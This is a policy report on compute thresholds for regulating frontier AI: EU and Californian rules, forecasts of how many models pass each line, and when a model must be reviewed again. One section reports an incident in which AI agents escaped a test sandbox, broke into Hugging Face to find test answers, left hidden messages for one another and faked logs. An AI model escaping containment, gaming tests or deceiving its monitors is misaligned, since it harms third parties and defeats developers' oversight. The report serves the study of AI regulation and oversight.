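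Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer" and has to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, including a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version would have covered only developers with at least $100 million in revenue, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final version has no revenue minimum for the basic duties.

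Revenue is an odd measure of who can afford the heavier duties. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $2 billion on training and still fall in the lighter tier because it earned nothing. A retailer with $600 million in sales would be in the heavier tier if it trained a single frontier model.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's law with inspiring the other two. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses California's 10^26 threshold and $500 million tier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws place duties only on model developers. A hospital or bank that uses Lark therefore has no duties under them. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect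 in January 2026, and a government decree under it applies safety duties starting at 10^26 FLOP. Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had used the same figure.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Lark, at 3.4 x 10^25 | Small model, at 3.8 x 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicator of a general-purpose model | 10^23 | Above | Above |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | Above | Below |
| California and New York | 10^26 | Below | Below |
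| South Korea | 10^26 | Below | Below |

Lark would need another 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP, almost twice its present total, before Larkfield became a frontier developer in California.

### How many models will pass each line

A fixed line catches more models every year as developers' budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to estimate how many. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. By the end of 2028, they forecast these totals:

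| Line | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They began with the total compute used for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in a database of notable models from 2017 to 2023.

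That pattern has been remarkably stable. Models up to a tenth the size of the year's largest run use about a tenth of all training compute, models up to half its size use about half, and so on. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 percent. If the pattern holds exactly, a simple formula gives the number of models released in a year above any line:

Number = ln(M/F)/s

In the formula, M is the compute of the year's largest run, F is the line, and s is the largest run's share of all training compute that year. Suppose s is 15 percent. With the line fixed at 10^25 FLOP, about 31 new models exceed it in a year whose largest run is 10^27 FLOP. If the next year's largest run is four times as large, the number rises to 40. If the law instead sets the line at one-tenth of the largest run, M/F is always 10 and the formula gives about 15 new models a year, however large the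 runs become.

Kumar and Manning's full simulation, which lets these quantities vary, gives nearly the same result. For 2025 to 2028, they forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. The count stays steady only if s does. For example, if ten companies trained equally large models instead of two, more models would be close in size to the largest.

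The choice of threshold considerably affects how many staff a regulator needs. The forecast implies an average of about 37 new models a year above 10^25 between April 2025 and the end of 2028, and about 21 above 10^26. If each full review takes a team six weeks, 37 models a year would occupy more than four teams, while 15 would occupy fewer than two. The forecast counts only original models, so later versions would add to all these figures.

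The forecast could be too high or too low. The database includes only models that count as notable, for example by having a large training budget or a million users, so it misses some smaller models. But some of the models it counts may be available only in China, beyond the reach of European or American law. The forecast also depends on data that end in 2023, before reinforcement learning took up a large part of developers' training budgets.

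Under a relative line, a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will be covered, because that depends on the largest run anyone else completes. The regulator also has to know the size of that run, which companies often keep secret. And Lark could fall below the line because a competitor trains something thirty times larger, even though Lark itself is no safer.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

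In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to that figure. Leading frontier models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argued that rules designed for the most advanced systems would therefore also apply to smaller companies and independent developers, and that they would find the costs harder to absorb than large laboratories would.

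The best argument for the lower line is a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A line at 10^26 therefore leaves out most of that year's models from a leading developer that any frontier law is meant to cover. California's law would still treat Anthropic as a frontier developer if one of its models passed 10^26, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to models below that line.

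The disclosure does not contradict the figure of 10^27 for leading models, because a developer releases several models a year and the largest may use many times more compute than the others. Outsiders can't check the claim, because companies rarely publish their compute totals. But the claim is more believable than most such statements because it supports a rule that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

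A full review would add little to the cost of training, even for the smaller companies Sacks has in mind. The European Commission uses a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which comes to $18 million at $2.50 an hour. The review, at the $280,000 estimated earlier, would add 1.6 percent to that, and 0.016 percent to the cost of a run of 10^27 FLOP. Sacks is right that the burden is proportionally much greater for the smaller developer, a hundred times greater in this example, but that developer can already spend $18 million on one run.

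The objection becomes serious if the line also triggers heavier duties. Six embedded evaluators at $300,000 each would add $1.8 million a year, or a tenth of the cost of that run. A small company might also have to hire lawyers and safety staff that a large one already employs.

California's Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, tries to deal with this by lowering the compute threshold and changing the second test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as setting the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that it would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

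Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would still apply the strongest duties only to large frontier developers, but it would define them by spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development instead of by revenue. Those companies would have to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state, which would give evaluators the legal standing that Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary arrangements lack. The laboratory with no revenue would now be in the heavier tier, and the start-up that trained a single $18 million model would usually be in the lighter one.

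SB 53 does not cover Larkfield, but under AB 1, Lark would be a frontier model, and Larkfield's $1.5 billion in annual spending would make it a large frontier developer.

Other critics think 10^25 is too high. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support a second California bill, which uses the same threshold to limit how companies use AI in their own research. But in *Analyzing SB 27*, they argue that training methods are improving so fast that a new model below 10^25 can probably beat larger models that are only months older. They also object that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its compute, so a company could pick the method that gives the most convenient answer.

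For a first filter that imposes only light duties, the case for a threshold of 10^25 is stronger than the case for 10^26. A law set at 10^26 misses most of one leading company's models, while one set at 10^25 gives regulators perhaps 16 more models a year to handle and adds a modest cost for a small developer. Sacks's objection is a good reason to base the expensive duties on a company's spending, as AB 1 does, but a weaker reason to leave the regulator unaware that a model exists.

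### Who can move the lines

The compute used in developers' largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. A threshold that made sense when legislators debated it may no longer make sense by the time it takes effect, so it matters who can change it and how long that takes.

On paper, the European Union can change its thresholds fastest. The European Commission can revise the 10^23 indicator at any time because the figure appears only in its own non-binding guidelines. The 10^25 presumption is in the AI Act, but the Commission can change it through a "delegated act", a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can also add other indicators, such as benchmark scores.

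In practice, the EU has been slow to revise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

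The delay is easier to understand given the disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it from 10^25 because too many ordinary models would soon pass that level. California's legislators now propose lowering theirs from 10^26 to 10^25 because it misses too many advanced models. Both concerns are reasonable, and together they form the dilemma Dean Ball described in 2024.

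California's formal procedure is slower. Under the text in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The department can only advise, so the Legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 more than three weeks before the department's first recommendation was due.

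Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan congressional draft, the Great American AI Act, that would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. South Korea's government can change its compute threshold by decree, without returning to the legislature. An American president can set or abolish a threshold in a day by executive order, as Biden and Trump did, so developers have little reason to build a compliance programme around one.

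Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by writing the method for setting the threshold into law, instead of a fixed number. For example, a regulator could publish a threshold every January equal to one-tenth of the largest training run reported to it the year before. Developers would know the figure for the whole year, and the number of covered models would stay near 15 if Kumar and Manning are right. But if the largest reported run rose from 5 x 10^26 to 2 x 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then be covered in the first year and exempt in the second, even though it could do the same things.

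## Finding capable models that fall below the line

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. A model trained with 9 x 10^24 FLOP avoids the European presumption of systemic risk today, as it would have in 2024, but today's model can do far more. These gains have come from better algorithms, training on the outputs of stronger models, reinforcement learning, and letting models work longer on each answer.

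### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same result with less compute, for example through a better model structure or better training settings. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023.

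If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of k each year, an ability that first took C FLOP will drop below a line F after t years:

t = ln(C/F)/ln(k)

Halving every eight months makes k about 2.8. For an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the formula gives these waits:

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly factor (k) | Below 10^26 after | Below 10^25 after |
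|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

In the middle case, the compute needed to train a model with an ability that only a few companies can afford today falls below California's line in just over two years. On H100 chips at $2.50 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, the training run would cost $1.8 billion now and $18 million once the compute needed had fallen to the European line, even if chips got no cheaper.

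The measurements end in 2023. If smaller models now trail larger ones by only months, as Lifland and colleagues believe, progress has sped up since then.

The rate also seems to depend on the size of the model. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that gain by removing important innovations from small models, but could explain less than a factor of ten. They then compared the transformer, the structure behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers.

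So small models have improved much more slowly than the headline rate, which is somewhat reassuring for a regulator worried about start-ups training at 10^23 FLOP. The regulator should be less reassured about models just below 10^25 FLOP, because they are large enough to get most of the benefit.

### Practice and borrowed skill

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a clear example of the other training methods. The base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to make an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek reports that this reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with nearly 2.8 million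 for training the base model.

Less than 4 percent more chip time therefore produced a large gain in one skill. Even a regulator who counted every operation correctly would have seen almost no change in the total. Gains in other skills may be smaller, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning in that a computer can check the answers. But a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into a test machine worked. Developers now use much more computing for this stage, as Larkfield does, so it accounts for more of the total than it did in 2025.

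DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The copy given extensive reinforcement learning scored 47 percent on the same competition, while the copy trained on answers from DeepSeek's stronger model scored 72.6 percent. A small developer can therefore do better by training on a leading model's answers than by repeating the leader's methods on a smaller scale.

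Larkfield's small model might be nearly as good as Lark at finding software flaws, but its European total is little more than a tenth of Lark's. That total leaves out the training of Lark itself. A rule based on spending would still miss a start-up that bought access to Lark and trained its own model on Lark's answers.

### More compute for each answer

An ordinary 1,000-token answer from Lark takes about 4 x 10^14 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. If a user instead has Lark make 100 attempts at a hard problem, reasoning for 100,000 tokens each time, and keeps the best result, that takes 4 x 10^18 FLOP. This is ten thousand times as much, and it adds nothing to Lark's training total. On the A100 chips assumed earlier, at 40 percent utilisation, it would take about nine chip-hours and cost $18. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, so the real cost might be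 a few times higher.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that what this means for regulation depends on whether developers spend the extra inference compute during training or when customers use a model.

If developers spend compute when customers use the model, somebody has to pay for it again on every task. The first systems to match human experts might then be expensive to run, which would limit their effect. Publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, because anyone who had them would still need a lot of chips to get the best results. Ord also expected this kind of scaling to undermine regulation based on training compute, since the amount used in training would no longer indicate what the system could do.

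Developers can use the compute during training by letting a model reason at length, training its successor to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeating the process with the successor. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, by searching for better moves than its first guess and then learning to guess those moves. Ord found the effects of using compute this way harder to predict. They might resemble the steady gains that once came from bigger pre-training runs, or the process might become a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

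European rules cover training better, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private training text, but they have no equivalent rule for inference by customers. High running costs offer some protection, as Ord suggests, but only for tasks that need enormous amounts of inference. A criminal group could easily afford $18, or even $18,000, for a way into a bank's network.

### What a rule on inference could use

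*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared how three sets of rules treat inference: the European AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code for frontier AI. Each used training compute or a similar benchmark as its trigger, and none attached a duty to inference. The comparison is small, with only one binding law in force, and it leaves out California. But California's definition of a frontier model also depends on training compute, so adding it would not change the pattern. The proposed SB 27 would depart from this pattern by limiting the compute that very large developers use for AI research, including running agents, though it would exempt compute used to serve customers.

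In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The second model would fall well below both the European and the Californian lines. The study lists other general ways to stay under a threshold, all of which build on existing models instead of training a new one from scratch.

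Ansari then rated 20 possible remedies by how soon a regulator could use them, based on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Remedies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, including reasoning; identifying customers; limiting how fast they can use a model; approving agents' actions; switching off a deployment |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Logging which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle a request; proving that a model ran inside a secure section of a chip |
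| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Using the energy consumed by each request as a regulatory measure |

The first row is the most useful to a regulator. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, so a law could set a threshold much like the one for training and require them to report any customer whose monthly use passed it. A high total would not show that the customer was doing anything dangerous, since a hospital summarising its records might use more tokens than a hacker. Checking further would mean reading what people had asked, which raises privacy problems that counting the compute used in a training run does not.

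The "deployable" rating is also generous. It means only that at least one major provider sells the underlying technology, which may not stop somebody determined to get round it. Ansari found that the ratings held only if the company running the model cooperated and its users had low or medium skill. None of the 20 remedies was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. People who download open weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards and run it where no provider counts its use.

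The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly more cautiously. One remedy rated deployable was the sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what a model can reach, but two of OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for the sandbox and used it to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

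The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents (running copies of the models) took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

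California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The 10^26 FLOP line was probably not the reason, since leading models use about ten times that much compute and no official has said that OpenAI's models fell short of it. Without the two models' training totals, however, outsiders can't confirm that they passed it.

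One of the models was unreleased, but this did not affect the reporting duty. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of [a developer's] frontier models", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), whether or not the public can use them. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill also describes regular reports to the state on the risks of using models internally, which would make little sense if unreleased models were exempt. In any case, GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July.

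The obstacle was the law's definition of an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial losses were limited.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them because OpenAI had designed the test to measure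 hacking, not deception. They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

Better evidence came in late August, after Snow had spoken. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. It is still unclear whether the attack showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part to satisfy. A lawyer could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated to break into another company, or that it did not, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths.

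The incident may therefore have been reportable after all. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that in December, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still considered it unclear whether the incident was reportable. Even the Assembly's August briefing had said the reporting duty applied to deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, without mentioning deception.

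Arnold and Llerena make a more basic criticism of the definition. Under SB 53, a company has to send a report only after it has determined whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but officials usually need a report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of serious security failures and unexpected dangerous abilities even if no harm followed. The reports can be short, so they would take little effort.

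New York legislators had considered something closer to this. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported in 2025 that their bill originally covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model escaping or acting without a user's request. That version would very probably have covered the July attack, but New York's final law uses the same definition as California's.

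In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which referred to AI agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols. The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, concluded that the state should expand incident reporting. According to the governor's summary, it also recommended that companies have independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. Neither change requires a lower compute threshold.

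Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change would have made no difference in July, when nobody was injured. The bill would also require companies to report loss-of-control incidents, which is more important for a case like this. Newsweek reports that the bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency.

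### When a filter can afford to miss models

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence, because a first filter doesn't have to catch every dangerous model if another trigger catches the ones it misses. Despite the criticism in *Beyond Training*, Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen. The text of SB 53 published by AGORA acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

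The defence depends on the triggers missing different models. Suppose developers produce 50 models with some dangerous ability in a year, and a compute threshold catches 40. If a rule based on company spending catches eight of the remaining ten, and incident reports reveal half of the rest, only one goes undetected. But the ten models below the threshold will come disproportionately from small developers, which a spending rule leaves out. If the spending rule catches only two of the ten, and incident reports reveal half of the rest, four go undetected.

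SB 53 has a worse version of this problem, because its incident rule uses the same compute threshold as its other duties. If a model trained with 9 x 10^25 FLOP broke into another company, the developer would have no duty to report it, whatever the harm. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to Sam McCandlish's disclosure, so the gap affects frontier developers as well as start-ups. An incident rule meant to catch what the compute threshold misses should apply to any general-purpose model, or at least have a much lower threshold.

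A broader rule would bring in more reports, many of them trivial. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cyberattack involving an AI company, and a small office could easily miss an important report among hundreds of minor ones. Arnold and Llerena would ease the burden by letting companies report most events periodically and requiring urgent notices only for the worst. The information seems worth the remaining burden. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, yet the state learned about the year's most informative incident from a victim's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary account.

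The investigation that followed also depended on OpenAI's consent. The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Embedded evaluators with a legal right of access could also have examined the earlier period.

A regulator can watch for several signs that its threshold is missing too many models:

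- Models below the line match the test scores that first led officials to worry about models above it, and the delay between the two is getting shorter.
- Leading developers release their main products below the line, as Anthropic apparently has in California.
- Reported training totals bunch just under the line. Budgets can produce the same pattern, so the regulator should look at whether the bunching appeared after the law did.
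- Developers apply their own strictest safeguards to models that the law exempts.
- Officials keep learning about serious incidents from victims or journalists, and the models involved turn out to be exempt.

Most of these signs depend on information that companies choose to publish. Testing a random sample of models below the line, as suggested earlier, would give the regulator its own evidence, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If evaluators test 20 models and find nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To lower that limit to 5 percent, they would need to test 59 models and find nothing dangerous. At two working days per model, this would take one team about six months, and by then the first results would be going out of date.

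## Deciding which changes to a model reopen a review

Developers usually keep changing a model after its first review, so someone has to sort each change into one of four groups. Some changes, such as a new colour scheme for the chat window, need no action. Others need a record that an evaluator can look up later, a short test like the two-day check assumed earlier, or another full review. The sorting greatly affects the workload, because ten teams could keep up with 400 versions a year only if a short check could clear about 19 in 20 of the versions that follow a first review.

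### The one-third test in the European Union

Under European rules, the effect of a change depends first on who made it. Orrick noted that the original developer's later work never creates a new model, so Larkfield's duties for Lark continue through every patch and training round. The small model trained on Lark's outputs has its own large training run, so it would count as a separate model.

Another company that modifies Lark can become the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Lark's first run took 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 8 x 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million on H100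 chips at the price used earlier.

Suppose a software company licenses Lark's weights and repeats Larkfield's reinforcement-learning round. If the company counts the compute for running the reference copy, the total is 10^25 FLOP and it becomes a provider. Without that compute, the total is 8 x 10^24 FLOP, which is exactly a third and so not enough. The Commission's annex on counting compute does not settle which total is right.

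A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the original model was trained with 10^27 FLOP, this fallback is a hundred times lower than a third of the actual figure. Companies that modify models therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

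The European Commission meant the test to apply to very few companies. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and that a company above it has to document only its own modification. This spares thousands of small firms from paperwork about a model they did not build. But the test measures compute, and a modification that uses little compute can change a model a lot. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly improved its model's mathematics with less than 4 percent more chip time. A company that did the same to someone else's model would be far below the one-third threshold, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes even less compute.

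### Trigger points and "similarly safe" models

Larkfield's own training never makes a new model under European law, so Larkfield needs another way to decide when to review Lark again. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure that developers can adopt to show they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

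A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework in which it names and justifies its "trigger points". At each point it runs "lighter-touch" tests, which can be automated. It can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute, or "affordances", meaning the tools and systems the model can use. Together, these criteria would cover all five of Larkfield's changes, including the two that use no training compute. But each developer chooses its own points, so Larkfield could use training compute alone if it could defend that choice to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit.

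In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before putting a model on the market, and again when events undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still holds. After a round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, Larkfield would repeat its hacking tests but might keep its results on pathogens if a short test showed no change.

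OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) shows how one developer applies the code. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer".

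The exemption for an imminent successor could apply often. A developer that launched a better model every seven weeks would be less than a month from its next launch about 60% of the time. Skipping the update does little harm if the successor replaces the old model immediately, but developers often keep selling old models for months.

OpenAI's wording on lighter tests is also loose. The company "may from time to time" run them at trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that the risks have changed. The release of an update can be established without a test, but often only the test would give a reason to believe that the risks have changed, so the second trigger is circular in the same way as a capability threshold.

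The idea of a "similarly safe" model is more useful. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a developer compares the model with one that has already met the code's requirements, looking at benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has enough information to do this. If the model passes, the developer can skip independent external evaluation and may not have to publish a summary of its report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

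The patched version of Lark is an easy case because it has the same architecture, nearly the same scores and one fewer flaw. Larkfield's small model is a harder case. Its scores may all be lower than Lark's, but it could have learned Lark's skill at finding software flaws without learning when to refuse. Most benchmarks measure what a model can do, so they would not reveal this.

### How the companies decide when to test again

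The first company policies called for new tests each time "effective compute", which allows for better training methods, had grown by a set multiple.

| Company | Early rule for repeat tests | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (September 2023) | A risk report every three to six months, and a published analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model (February 2026) |
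| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (December 2023) | Tests tied to new models, new kinds of deployment and unexpected gains (April 2025); reviews between stages (November 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | A new assessment of a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance (September 2025) |

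The early rules differed more than they appeared to in how often they required testing. If effective compute had grown a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would have required six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its fourfold compute threshold but lengthened the time limit to six months.

These multiples suited a period when most progress came from bigger training runs, but they are much less informative about a model that improves because it has new tools or more time to think. The later rules track risk more closely, but they use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material". Nobody can check whether a gain was meaningful in the way that an outsider with the training figures could have checked whether effective compute had doubled.

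OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, ties safeguards to two levels of capability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The framework covers some design changes, including the release of weights. It also covers updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable, though OpenAI would need to run at least a quick test to detect the added capability.

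OpenAI tightened its controls on an upcoming model, Astra, before tests of its capabilities were conclusive. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside reinforcement learning and tests. Many research jobs stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. Acting this early slowed OpenAI's work, but waiting would have left a possibly dangerous model running under the old controls. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together.

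### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, use by employees, and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. A change in who uses the model and where triggers the review, even if the weights stay the same.

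A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains why the first move matters so much. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed environment because it does not yet trust the model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk.

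Before that move, OpenAI tests the model for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. It also replays records of past work by Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. It checks how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the alerts from staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

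This is close to what Larkfield needs for its internal agents, because a review before staff use would examine them before they got onto the internet. The reviews also seem to have some effect on what OpenAI releases. The company says it delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards, EconoTimes reports.

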